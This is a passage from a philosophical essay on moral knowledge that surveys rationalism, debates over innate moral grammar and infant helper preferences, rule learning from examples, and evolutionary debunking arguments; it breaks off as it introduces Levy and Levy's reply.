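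Even a modest principle can be useful when we combine it with observation. If we know a priori that hurting someone counts against an act, we have the kind of premise Hume found missing. When we see that Tom is hurting Sam, it follows that Tom has a reason to stop. He should stop unless something outweighs that reason, and we may be able to see that nothing does. Likewise, someone who knows that other people's suffering matters can learn by visiting a plantation that there is a strong reason to abolish slavery. Rationalists therefore need to show only that we can know by reason the principles that observation doesn't supply, not that we can know every moral truth by reason alone.

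### A community with different concepts

Suppose that the people of a remote valley have no concept of wrongness but organise their lives around a concept of *dishonour*. Torturing a captive for fun brings no dishonour on the torturer, so they do it at festivals. They are right that the torture is not dishonourable in their sense. They have no belief about whether it is *wrong*, because they lack that concept.

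The fixed points still apply to them. On Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's view, the concept of wrongness exists whether or not the people in the valley use it, so what they do to the captive is wrong. They are ignorant of this, as people without the concept of a prime number are ignorant of Euclid's theorem. But if we told them, they could ask why they should care about what is wrong rather than what is dishonourable. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call an alternative system of this kind "schmorality". They agree that the question is excellent but don't try to answer it in their paper, because it is a difficulty for every kind of moral realism.

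Bengson and colleagues return to it ten years later, arguing that moral requirements give everyone strong reasons to act, whatever they want. They explain these reasons by whether an act is *befitting*. Roughly, torturing a captive would be an unfitting way to treat someone who has worth, and this would give the people of the valley a reason to stop. The people of the valley might reply that they care about what is fitting for a warrior, and that torture is fitting for one. To answer them, a realist has to say that some ways of deciding what to do are better than others, and not only by their own standards.

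The case changes if the people of the valley, like those of Moral Twin Earth, use a word just as we use "wrong" but sincerely deny that it applies to torturing captives. If they have our concept of wrongness, then people can have that concept and still reject a fixed point. If they don't have it, they only seem to disagree with us.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can avoid this dilemma because they allow that someone can have a concept without fully grasping it. A man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh has the concept of arthritis but misunderstands it, since arthritis affects only joints. His doctor can correct him, but the two communities have no expert on wrongness whom they both already trust. The people of the valley may think that *we* have failed to grasp the concept, and we can answer them only by relying on our own understanding of what is wrong.

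### Whether reason needs inborn starting points

A nativist can accept that people reason about morality and still say that reasoning has to start somewhere. If I conclude that it is wrong to kick the dog because it is wrong to cause pointless pain, I need a reason to believe the general claim. I may have inferred it from another moral claim, but I can't have inferred every moral claim from an earlier one. The nativist concludes that people must be born with the first ones.

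A person who could not reason at all could not learn to do it by being given more beliefs. In a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts some premises but refuses to draw the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the others are true the conclusion must be too. The tortoise still won't draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another premise, and so on forever. At some point a reasoner just has to make the inference. Humans are plausibly born able to make some simple inferences, or develop the ability without learning it.

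Someone could be born with a rule of inference but no moral premises. Suppose a girl is born disposed to infer Q whenever she believes P and "if P, then Q." She can use this rule to conclude that Tom is doing something wrong, but only if she already believes that if he is hurting Sam for no reason, he is doing something wrong. A slaveholder can use the same rule to conclude that he may sell a child, if he believes that he may sell anything he owns. The rule is equally valid in both cases and doesn't help either of them choose the right premise.

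The nativist is therefore right that reasoners need moral premises but has not shown that these are inborn. People can get a premise without inferring it from another. The girl who counts matches comes to see that two and two must make four, though she was not born believing it. Similarly, Audi's view requires only that people come to understand that torture for fun is wrong, which may take years of experience. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also allow that we can know a claim a priori after learning its concepts from experience.

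People also learn many moral beliefs from their parents. Swinburne (2024), in *How to Define 'Moral Realism'*, argues that we can begin with the basic beliefs we already have and improve them by reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting our principles and our judgements about particular cases until they fit together. A woman brought up to think that everyone deserves a fair hearing, and also that servants should never answer back, may notice the conflict and give up the second belief. But a person who starts with bad enough beliefs might make them consistent by giving up the good ones, for example by deciding that servants don't deserve a fair hearing. So the method only works if some of the starting beliefs are roughly right, whether they are inborn or learned from parents.

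A nativist may still ask why torture for fun seems wrong to almost everyone who thinks about it. Huemer's account is compatible with the answer that humans are born with a bias that makes the claim that it is wrong seem true as soon as they understand it. The intuition would justify their belief, as Huemer says, but the bias would explain why they have the intuition. Such a bias isn't knowledge, and it might have made a false claim seem true instead. Evolutionary critics of moral knowledge rely on this possibility.

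The conceptual account may support nativism even more strongly. Suppose that having the concept of wrongness involves being disposed to accept that torture for fun is wrong. If children are born disposed to form that concept, as Kant thinks they are with the concept of virtue on Vanzo's reading, then they are born disposed to accept a moral truth. This is close to Leibniz's view. But the disposition would still not be an innate belief if children must reflect on particular acts before they can form the concept, just as Kant thinks they must reflect on their own judgements to form the concept of substance. The nativist needs evidence that children form the concept, or make the judgement, without this kind of learning.

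## Evidence on whether human moral judgement is innate

Susan Dwyer, Marc Hauser and John Mikhail have argued that children make moral judgements they could not have learned to make. They model their argument on Chomsky's argument for an innate universal grammar. A four-year-old who turns "The dog that is asleep is hungry" into a question will say "Is the dog that is asleep hungry?" She won't say "Is the dog that asleep is hungry?", although she would get that by moving the first "is" to the front. She is following a rule about sentence structure that neither she nor most adults could state. Dwyer, Hauser and Mikhail think children are born with a moral grammar that works similarly.

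### The trolley cases

Much of the evidence for a moral grammar comes from imaginary cases. In one, a runaway train is about to kill five people, and Denise can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In another, Frank is on a footbridge and can stop the train only by pushing a heavy man into its path. In a study published in 2007, Hauser, Mikhail and three colleagues put these cases to about 5,000 visitors to a website. They found that 85 per cent thought Denise may turn the train, but only 12 per cent thought Frank may push the man. Most people who judged the two cases differently could not give an adequate reason for doing so.

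According to Mikhail, people unconsciously work out the structure of an act before they judge it. They order the events, identify what causes what, pick out the good and bad effects, and separate what the person intends from what he only foresees. They then apply the principle of double effect, which sometimes permits a harm that is a side effect of doing good but forbids the same harm as a means. Frank lays hands on a man without his consent and uses the man's body to stop the train, so the harm is his means of saving the five. Denise turns the train onto a side track, where it kills one person. She would save the five even if the side track were empty, so the death is a side effect.

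The two cases also differ in that Frank has to push someone and Denise doesn't. The researchers therefore added a pair in which the side track loops back to the main line, so that turning the train helps only if something on the loop stops it. Ned turns the train towards a heavy man, whose body will stop it. Oscar turns it towards a heavy object, which will stop it, but a man standing in front of the object will die. Ned uses a man as a means and Oscar doesn't, though neither touches anyone. Of the participants, 72 per cent judged Oscar's act permissible and 56 per cent judged Ned's permissible. The difference is 16 percentage points, compared with 73 between Denise and Frank. People do seem to care whether a harm is a means, but most of the difference between Denise and Frank probably comes from something else, such as a dislike of pushing people to their deaths.

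### The poverty of the moral stimulus

These judgements could be learned or innate. Mikhail argues that they are at least partly innate, using a moral version of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. The lecture notes *Origins of Moral Psychology* set out the general form of such arguments. Applied to the trolley cases, it runs as follows:

1. Young children judge a harm more severely when it is a means than when it is a side effect.
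2. To learn this distinction from experience, they would need some crucial evidence, such as an adult explaining it or correcting them when they miss it.
3. Children do not get this evidence.
4. So they do not learn the distinction from experience alone.
5. Whatever people do not learn from experience alone, they acquire with the help of something innate.
6. So children acquire the distinction with the help of something innate.

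The argument is valid, but its conclusion is modest, because the "something innate" could be a moral principle or just a general tendency to pay attention to people's goals. The evidence for the first premise is also mixed. Sandra Pellizzoni and colleagues reported in 2010 that most three- to five-year-olds approve of diverting a danger towards one person to save five, but not of pushing someone into its path. As with the adults' answers about Denise and Frank, this might only show an objection to pushing.

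Mikhail makes a broader case in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008), a reply to Chandra Sripada, who doubted that children need innate moral principles. Mikhail says Sripada wrongly assumes that children learn simple commands such as "don't hit other children". He thinks that even young children's moral judgements resemble a well-developed legal code, with abstract theories of crime, contract and agency. For example, he cites evidence that five- and six-year-olds excuse a person who acts on a false belief about the facts but not one who acts on a false moral belief. They would forgive a boy who takes another child's coat because he thinks it is his own, but not a boy who thinks there is nothing wrong with taking coats, a distinction few parents explain to their children.

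However, a child may have learned something even if nobody explicitly taught it to her. Poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments are controversial even in linguistics, where researchers can search recordings of what children hear. The linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz concluded in 2002 that nobody had produced a good example. *Origins of Moral Psychology* identifies only one since then, from a 2003 study of what 18-month-olds know about grammar. Nobody has searched children's moral experience as thoroughly, so it is harder to be confident about what they could not have learned from it.

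### What children see and hear

Dwyer's version of the argument is about the difference between moral rules and conventions. Psychologists ask children whether it would be all right to hit someone if the teacher allowed it. From about age three, many children say no, but say they could wear pyjamas to school if the teacher allowed it. Parents forbid both, and Dwyer argues that they rarely say anything from which a child could learn the difference.

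Parents can show children the difference between hurting someone and breaking a convention without explaining it, though. The psychologist Judith Smetana observed mothers with their toddlers and found that they tended to talk about the victim when a child hurt someone, but to tell the child to stop or say that he was making a mess when he broke a convention. Children can also learn the difference from experience. A girl who gets hit finds out that it hurts, and can work out that it would still hurt if the teacher allowed it, whereas a classmate arriving in pyjamas doesn't hurt her.

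In *Moral Nativism: A Sceptical Response* (2010), the philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that adults fill children's lives with stories, gossip, praise and explicit rules, which make morality much easier to learn than it would be for a child working it out alone. Sterelny also thinks nativists make too much of the fact that moral judgements are quick and hard to explain. A good chess player can see at once that a move is bad and may struggle to say why, but this skill is learned. Unlike judgements about grammar, moral judgements also respond to argument. A philosopher may persuade you that eating meat is wrong, but no argument will make "Is the dog that asleep is hungry?" sound like good English.

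Mikhail could reply that chess players have usually studied thousands of games, while five-year-olds have not studied crimes in anything like those numbers. But five-year-olds have seen and heard about many quarrels. The disagreement is about how much a child can learn from these quarrels, and the trolley cases alone are not enough to settle it.

### Rules against harm

If children are born with moral rules, we might expect every society to have them. Prinz uses examples from animals to distinguish several forms that an innate morality could take. Some innate traits are fixed, like many insect behaviours. Others can take a few different forms. For example, when the male that leads a group of blue-headed wrasse dies, the largest female becomes male. Starlings are born with a system that evolved for learning songs but does not determine which songs they learn. Prinz finds the evidence that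 morality is innate in any of these ways unpersuasive.

The best candidate for a fixed moral rule is a ban on harming the innocent. Prinz replies that among the Ilongot people of Luzon, in the Philippines, a boy did not count as a man until he had beheaded an innocent person from another village. A nativist can say that the rule has exceptions and that societies disagree about what they are. Prinz thinks this makes the rule empty, because "avoid harm except where it is all right not to" would be just as true with any other action in place of "harm".

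This goes a little too far, because people are usually expected to give a reason for hitting someone but not for whistling, and a rule against hitting people without a reason is not empty. But children could learn this expectation from the complaints of people who get hit. Prinz adds that no society would be stable if its members harmed one another freely, and that people rarely gain anything from harming others.

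Our distress at seeing others suffer doesn't settle whether moral judgement is innate either. Prinz suggests that another person's scream upsets us because it is a sign of danger, as the sight of a bear would be. This can't be the whole explanation, because people also weep at films when they are in no danger. But he also thinks that we are naturally sociable and care about our friends, and that people who care about one another will tend to make rules against harm.

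Moral grammarians can accept much of this, because the innate principles they propose can vary between societies, more like the wrasse's settings than an insect's fixed reflexes. For example, every society might ban intentional killing but differ in whom the ban protects. This explains something only if the number of possible settings is small. Prinz's examples of societies that permit harm for punishment, conquest, beauty and fun suggest that the number is large.

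### Learning a rule from a few examples

Shaun Nichols and four colleagues accept that children get little evidence about moral distinctions but deny that children need much. Their paper *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) uses the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words. When a narrow hypothesis and a wide one both fit the examples, the principle favours the narrow one, and does so more strongly as examples accumulate.

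Suppose a girl is trying to work out which rule her parents are enforcing. The narrow rule forbids hitting, kicking, biting and pushing another child. The wide rule also forbids standing by while someone else does any of these. She hears her parents scold one child for hitting, another for biting and another for pushing. All three examples fit both rules, but if the wide rule were the right one, she would expect to hear somebody scolded for standing by.

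To put numbers on this, assume that each kind of act a rule forbids is equally likely to come up. The probability of a particular example is then 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the wide one. For three examples, the probabilities are:

- narrow rule: (1/4)³ = 1/64
- wide rule: (1/8)³ = 1/512

The examples are eight times as probable under the narrow rule, so they favour it by 8 to 1. After five such examples, the probabilities are 1/1,024 under the narrow rule and 1/32,768 under the broader one, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 32 to 1. A single scolding for standing by would rule out the narrow rule.

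Her conclusion also depends on what she believed at the start. If she initially thought the wide rule 16 times as likely as the narrow one, she would still favour it by 2 to 1 after three examples. Two more examples would lead her to favour the narrow rule by 2 to 1.

Children could learn from examples, without anyone explaining it, that a rule forbids causing an outcome but doesn't forbid allowing it. Nichols and colleagues looked at recorded conversations between parents and young children and found that nearly all the parents' remarks about bad behaviour concerned what someone had done, not what someone had allowed. They also taught adults unfamiliar rules through examples of people breaking them. When every example showed someone deliberately bringing about an outcome, participants usually inferred that the rule did not apply to someone who merely allowed it. When the examples included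 people who left things as they found them, participants tended to infer that the rule covered allowing the outcome as well.

One result seems at first to be a problem for the theory. A single example was enough to make participants favour the narrow rule, but by the calculation above one example favours it by only 2 to 1. Participants seem to have expected narrow rules from the start, and a nativist could say that this expectation is innate. Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols tested another explanation in 2017, that people expect narrow rules because most of the rules they have learned are narrow. They taught some participants three rules against allowing an outcome and others three rules against producing one. Those who had learned the rules against allowing were more likely to think the next rule also forbade allowing an outcome. So experience can change the expectation, though it could still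 have been innate to begin with.

Nichols and Gerald Gaus applied a similar approach to the assumption that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, which Mikhail includes in his moral grammar. They found that people who had learned a set of prohibitions did assume that other acts were permitted. But people who had learned a set of permissions assumed that other acts were forbidden.

Most of these participants were adults who had been learning rules all their lives, so the experiments don't show that toddlers learn morality this way. In a 2023 study, Scott Partington, Nichols and Tamar Kushnir tested 120 children. The children saw members of one unfamiliar group breaking a new rule and were asked whether it also applied to another group. Seven- and eight-year-olds used the statistical evidence to decide. Five- and six-year-olds tended to think it applied to everyone, whatever the evidence.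 This is a difficulty for the theory, because Mikhail's examples of sophisticated moral judgement come from children of that age or younger.

The 8 to 1 figure also depends on how often children get the chance to break each part of a rule. Toddlers often hit each other but rarely get the chance to stop a fight. If only one in ten violations of the wide rule would be a case of standing by, the probability that three examples would all be hitting or biting is 0.9³, or about 0.73, even if the wide rule is correct. The examples would then favour the narrow rule by only about 1.4 to 1.

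A child needs certain abilities and assumptions before she can learn rules this way. She has to be able to think of both rules, so she must already distinguish hurting someone from letting someone get hurt. She must take a scolding as a sign that someone broke a rule, not just that her mother is tired. She also needs some idea of how her parents' examples relate to the rule, and some initial view of which rules are likely. Nichols's theory doesn't explain where all of this comes from, and some of it may be innate. But a child needs much the same abilities and assumptions to learn a board game, and none of them is a belief about what is right or wrong.

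A child who infers a moral rule from what adults enforce learns her society's rule. Suppose she grows up in a slaveholding society and sees adults protect only free children from being hit. She should conclude that the rule against hitting protects only free children. She would be right about her society's rule, but if slavery is wrong, she would not have learned a moral truth.

### Nature, nurture and culture

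Nichols's learner infers a rule that the adults already have. Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, argues that moral psychologists pay too little attention to this kind of cultural inheritance. She distinguishes between information we inherit through our genes, information we get from our own experience of the world, and culture, which we acquire from other people. In her example of culture, West African children learn from adults how to scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. A child who looked for a safe method by trial and error would probably die before finding one.

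A child learns *about* other people when she sees a boy cry after another boy hits him. She learns *from* them when she picks up something they already know or believe, such as her mother's conviction that hitting is shameful, even if her mother doesn't intend to teach her. Heyes says adults may "leak" their morality through emotional behaviour or word choice. If children get much of their morality this way, cultural change could make moral codes better at holding societies together without any genetic change.

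Heyes uses the term "cognitive gadgets" for ways of thinking that develop like this, and has argued that language and the ability to understand other minds are among them. She spent about a year reading moral psychology to find out whether morality is one too, and wrote, "So far, I have failed." One reason she gives is that researchers rarely observe what children have the chance to learn in their everyday lives. Laboratory experiments can show how children could learn morality, but not how they actually learn it.

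Heyes is more confident that the field is biased towards nativism. Many psychologists think people are born with a tendency to catch other people's emotions, partly because newborns cry when they hear crying. Heyes cites a 1971 study in which newborns cried more at recordings of their own cries than at another newborn's. If the response were innate empathy, she argues, it should be stronger for someone else's cries. She suggests that babies cry when they are distressed, hear themselves, and so learn to connect the sound with the feeling. In another experiment, adults smiled while watching people grimace and grimaced while watching people smile. After only 16 trials, they were more likely to smile when someone else grimaced.

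The evidence on crying is less clear than Heyes suggests, because other studies have found that newborns are more distressed by another newborn's cry than by their own. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues cite several of these studies as evidence of a primitive form of empathy. But Heyes is right that developing early doesn't show that a trait is innate, since infants learn quickly.

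### Helpers and hinderers

Experiments with infants might avoid this problem by testing children before they have had much chance to learn. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published the best-known one in 2007. Infants of six and ten months watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. In some scenes a second shape, the helper, pushed the climber up, and in others a third shape, the hinderer, pushed it down. An experimenter then offered the infants the helper and the hinderer. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. When the shape on the hill was a lifeless object with no eyes, infants showed no clear preference between the shape that pushed it up and the one that pushed it down.

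Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped but not at the bottom after being hindered. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* they proposed that infants chose the helper simply because they like bouncing. When they made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested bouncing against another cue, whether the climber kept its eyes on the top of the hill. She found that infants preferred the helper when it did, and argued that the eyes of Scarf's climber had not made its goal clear.

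Other laboratories have had trouble repeating the result. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) twice failed to replicate a related study in which 75 per cent of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another open a box. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the hill study with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. According to a review that Heyes cites, only 37 per cent of other researchers' experiments had found the preference by 2018.

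The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together, and was reported by Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, including Hamlin, in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and included 567 in the analysis. Among infants who saw a character being helped or hindered, 49.34 per cent chose the helper, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. When the climber was replaced with a lifeless object, 55.85 per cent chose the character that pushed it up the hill, which was also not significantly different from chance. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference for helpers in the hill experiment is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later or doesn't exist.

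Hamlin has since found the preference in a different scene. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors*, showed infants videos of a puppet bear that drops its ball. One rabbit always gives the ball back, and another always runs off with it. Of 24 eleven-month-olds, 22 then looked longer at the helpful rabbit. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin count the ManyBabies study among the failures to replicate, but say that infants prefer helpers overall when researchers combine all the results.

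Both findings could be correct, because the ball scene may be easier to follow than the hill, and looking at a rabbit takes less effort than reaching for one. But the preference is fragile. In a second experiment, Woo and colleagues had one rabbit do the opposite of its usual act on the last of five occasions. Only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the rabbit that had helped more, and infants did not seem to notice the change. When the odd act came first, infants showed no sign of preferring the more helpful rabbit. It seems that one exception can make infants lose track of which rabbit is the helper, even if they like helpers.

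### Five-day-old babies

The newborn study by Geraci and colleagues, published in 2025, may be more important, because an eleven-month-old has had plenty of time to learn that some people give things back. They tested babies about five days old at a hospital in Catania, Sicily. The babies saw two looping animations side by side, each showing two faceless grey balls. In the first experiment, one animation showed a ball approaching the other ball, and the second animation showed it backing away. Babies looked at the approach for an average of 44.5 seconds and at the avoidance for 25.1 seconds, and 14 of the 18 looked longer at the approach.

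The second experiment used a simple version of the hill. A ball twice started up a slope and slid back, and then another ball pushed it to the top or to the bottom. Babies looked at the helping scene for 45.6 seconds and at the hindering scene for 30.1 seconds, and again 14 of 18 preferred helping. A third experiment repeated this with 18 more babies, with almost the same result. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

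In the first two experiments, other babies saw the same pushes or approaches, but the ball that received them never moved by itself. These babies showed no significant preference overall, which suggests that the main result was not just due to a liking for upward movement. The comparison is imperfect, because in the first half of the second experiment, the babies who saw the inert ball looked longer at it when the other ball pushed it down. The third experiment had no such group because the lead researcher was moving universities and lost access to newborns. The groups were small, and every baby was White and Italian, so other laboratories need to repeat the work.

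If the result holds up, it is hard to see how the babies could have learned the preference. They had never seen anyone pushed up a hill, and people approach newborns for painful heel pricks as well as for feeding. But Geraci and colleagues do not claim that the preference is moral. The two balls in the helping scene move in the same direction, and newborns may just like watching things that move together.

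### Which kind of innateness the evidence supports

Almost all of this evidence is compatible with an innate capacity to learn. Nichols's learner needs one, as does a child who picks up her mother's attitudes. Infants who can follow what a puppet is trying to do, or tell one rabbit from another, can more easily learn how people treat each other. But even sceptics about moral nativism accept innate capacities like these.

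The newborn study is also some evidence of an innate bias towards watching people, or balls, that approach each other and join in what the other is doing. A child with this bias would probably find it easier to learn norms about kindness than norms about cruelty, though no one has shown this. The case for an innate principle is weaker. Adults in many countries respond similarly to the trolley cases, but they could have learned the distinction from experience, and a dislike of pushing may explain much of the pattern.

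There is no good evidence that any moral belief is innate. Hamlin argued in 2013 that some aspects of human morality are innate. She defines a moral sense as, in part, a tendency to see some individuals as good and deserving reward, and others as bad and deserving punishment. According to *Origins of Moral Psychology*, she looks for three signs of this sense: helpfulness, telling helpful acts from harmful ones, and a willingness to reward or punish. An infant could show all three without thinking that anyone had done wrong, just as a dog may be gentle with children, prefer a neighbour who feeds it to one who kicks it, and bite the one who kicks it.

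A preference for helpers could be a preference for useful companions. Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, tested what infants of 14 and 15 months expect a helper to do next. After seeing one character help a climber and another hinder it, 52 infants looked longer when the hinderer then helped the same climber than when the helper did (20.9 seconds against 17.2), which suggests surprise. When the character in need was new, they looked for about the same time whether the helper or the hinderer helped (19.6 seconds against 19.4). In a later experiment, infants used a helper's choices to work out which of several characters it cared about most. The infants seem to have inferred that the helper was fond of the climber rather than kind in general.

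This doesn't prove that infants never judge character. Woo and colleagues cite several studies in which infants did expect a helper or hinderer to treat someone new in the same way. It is also uncertain whether infants understand helping as making someone else better off. *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* reports "somewhat inconclusive" results for 12-month-olds. But even if an infant did judge that a hinderer was mean, that would not be a judgement that hindering is *wrong*.

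Some infant preferences are also a poor match for morality. In 2013 Hamlin and three colleagues reported that infants of 9 and 14 months who had chosen between crackers and green beans preferred puppets that were nice to a puppet with the same taste as theirs. But they also preferred puppets that were nasty to one with the other taste. If both preferences are innate and we treat the liking for helpers as knowledge that helping is good, we need a reason not to treat the other preference as knowledge that people who like the wrong food deserve to suffer. We know which preference to approve of only because we already have moral beliefs, and we have to justify those beliefs without appealing to the infants' preferences.

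## The argument that evolved moral beliefs are not knowledge

If psychologists ever find moral beliefs that people form without learning them, the most likely source would be natural selection, which favours whatever helps animals survive and reproduce. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that inborn beliefs will explain moral knowledge. An animal with false beliefs about pain tends to get hurt, but a mother who believes she ought to feed her children will tend to have more surviving children than one who doesn't, whether or not the belief is true.

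Evolutionary debunking arguments start from this difference. According to these arguments, if moral realism is true, our moral beliefs are unjustified, because natural selection shaped them regardless of whether they were true. The two best-known versions, by the philosophers Sharon Street and Richard Joyce, appeared in 2006.

### The pill and the bees

In *The Evolution of Morality*, Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. You have always believed that he lost, but then you discover that you believe it because somebody once slipped you the pill. Joyce thinks you should give up your confidence until you have looked for evidence. The discovery is an undercutting defeater, like the red lamp shining on the table, because it undermines your belief without showing that Napoleon won.

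Someone who took the pill could check their belief about the battle by reading a history of it, but if natural selection gave us our moral beliefs, it is harder to say what we could check them against.

Charles Darwin suggested how different our moral beliefs might have been. Worker bees kill their brothers, and queens kill daughters who could replace them. *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* (Hopster, 2018) quotes Darwin as saying that if humans grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of stopping them. These people would presumably be as sure of their duties as we are of ours. Unless their way of life somehow justified the killing, a moral realist would have to say that they were wrong and that selection had made them feel certain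 anyway.

### Street's dilemma

Many animals experience some kinds of behaviour, such as protecting their young, as called for. Street's argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* begins with the claim that selection shaped these basic tendencies in our ancestors, and that our considered moral judgements grew out of them. She thinks that if the tendencies had been very different, our judgements would have been very different too. She doesn't claim that anyone inherits a specific belief such as "I should repay favours".

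A realist has to explain how this influence is related to the moral truths. Street argues that the realist faces a problem whether or not the two are related.

Suppose natural selection has pushed our moral beliefs in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might arrive, but only by a remarkable coincidence. The realist could say that we have since corrected our beliefs by reasoning. Street replies that we test moral judgements against other moral judgements, which selection also influenced.

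Suppose instead that there is a relation. The obvious one is that our ancestors did better at surviving and reproducing if they could recognise moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account, and points out that it is a scientific hypothesis with a rival, which she calls the adaptive link account. The two explain parents' belief that they should look after their children as follows:

- **Tracking account:** It is true, independently of what anyone thinks, that parents should look after their children. Some of our ancestors were able to recognise this truth, and recognising it helped them to reproduce.
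- **Adaptive link account:** Parents who felt that they should look after their children tended to do it. More of their children survived, and inherited the tendency.

Street thinks the adaptive link account is better science. It is simpler, since it doesn't mention moral truths, and it is clear about why the belief was useful. The tracking account doesn't explain why recognising a moral truth should help anyone to have children. It also needs a separate explanation for tendencies that most realists think are mistaken, such as caring less about people from other groups. The adaptive link account explains these in the same way as parental love.

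Street concludes that we should give up realism and keep moral knowledge. As a constructivist, she holds that our attitudes make moral claims true. If selection shaped those attitudes, it is no coincidence that our moral beliefs are often true.

### Joyce's conclusion

Street's argument is mainly about why we have the moral beliefs we do, while Joyce wants to explain why humans make moral judgements at all. A hunter who has agreed to share his catch, for example, may be tempted to eat it alone because he is hungry now, even though sharing will benefit him later, when his companions share with him. He is less likely to talk himself out of sharing if he thinks that he *must* share than if he merely thinks it is a good idea. Joyce suggests that selection favoured people who could think this way because they cooperated more reliably.

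This story doesn't require it to be true that the hunter must share. Joyce concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified. Street keeps moral knowledge by giving up realism and holding that moral truths depend on our attitudes, but Joyce doesn't take that option and is a sceptic about morality. He has also suggested that we might keep using moral language as a useful fiction.

The philosopher Michael Ruse sometimes goes further. As Hopster reports, he imagines two worlds that are identical except that only one contains objective morality. People in both would think and act the same way, so Ruse sees no need to suppose that objective morality exists. This is close to Harman's argument about the burning cat, and it needs the extra premise that we shouldn't believe in facts that don't help explain anything. Street and Joyce need to show only that, if realism were true, we would have no good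 reason to think our moral beliefs match the moral facts, not that there are no such facts.

### Ten moral questions

If selection had nothing to do with moral truth, our moral beliefs would be unlikely to match it. With ten yes-or-no moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to break a promise to a stranger, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. One set has all ten right, 10 have nine right and 45 have eight right, so 56 have at least eight right. If selection was equally likely to give us any of the 1,024 sets, the chance of getting at least eight right is 56 in 1,024, or about 5.5 per cent. Someone who did get eight right would be like the juror who decides by tossing a coin, and would not know any of those answers.

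We can work this out without knowing a single right answer, but the result depends on three assumptions.

One assumption in the calculation is that each answer is as likely to be wrong as right. If each of the ten answers had an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance of at least eight being right would be about 68 per cent. Realists and debunkers disagree about how likely each answer is to be right, and the calculation can't settle this because it has to assume a figure.

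Another assumption is that getting one question right doesn't make us more likely to get the others right. Suppose all ten questions ask whether we should help somebody, and an inborn sympathy leads us to say yes every time. If the true answer is also the same every time, we will get either all ten right or none. If those two outcomes are equally likely, the chance of getting at least eight right is 50 per cent.

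The calculation also assumes only two possible answers to each question. With four equally likely answers, the chance of at least eight right falls to about 1 in 2,400. Street makes the chance of being right look very small by counting every logically possible judgement, including that plants are worth more than people. Someone who agrees with Cuneo and Shafer-Landau that some moral claims are conceptual truths will say that moral concepts rule out many of these judgements.

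Long odds are not enough for the debunker in any case. Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, points out that there are many possible systems of belief about any subject, and at most one is right. If that alone were a reason to doubt our moral beliefs, it would be a reason to doubt all our beliefs, and evolution would have nothing to do with it. She compares two people who doubt that you can see the wall is green. A sceptic says that your senses *might* be deceiving you. An optometrist says that you have failed a test for colour blindness. Vavova thinks the debunker has to be like the optometrist, and sets out the argument this way:

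1. Moral truths do not depend on our attitudes.
2. Evolutionary forces have influenced our moral beliefs.
3. These forces favour fitness, not moral truth.
4. The beliefs that increase fitness and the true moral beliefs come apart.
5. So we have good reason to think that our moral beliefs are mistaken.

The fourth step is the hardest to establish. It doesn't follow from the third, because a belief could be both useful and true. *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon, 2024) compares evolution to a roulette wheel to try to support the conclusion without assuming anything about what is right or wrong. If each pocket of the wheel stands for a different set of moral beliefs, and the sets largely contradict one another, then most of them must contain many false beliefs.

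Koon thinks evolution resembles roulette because small changes in conditions can have large effects. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6 per cent of their genes, but chimpanzees are far more violent. According to the primatologist Richard Wrangham, this is because chimpanzees had to compete for food with gorillas, which did not live on the bonobos' side of the Congo River. Koon argues that if a few thousand gorillas made that much difference, small changes in our own past could have given us very different moral beliefs.

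But the apes differ in how they behave, and we don't know how much their moral beliefs would differ if they had any. More aggressive humans might still have thought aggression was wrong. Koon also accepts that some tendencies, such as seeing one's own pain as bad and loving one's children, would have evolved under almost any conditions, so chance had little influence on what selection led us to believe about pain and children.

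### Whether selection shaped our moral beliefs

Most philosophers who discuss these arguments take the evolutionary story for granted, but Arnon Levy and Yair Levy (2020) argue in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* that the evidence is against both Joyce's version of it and Street's.

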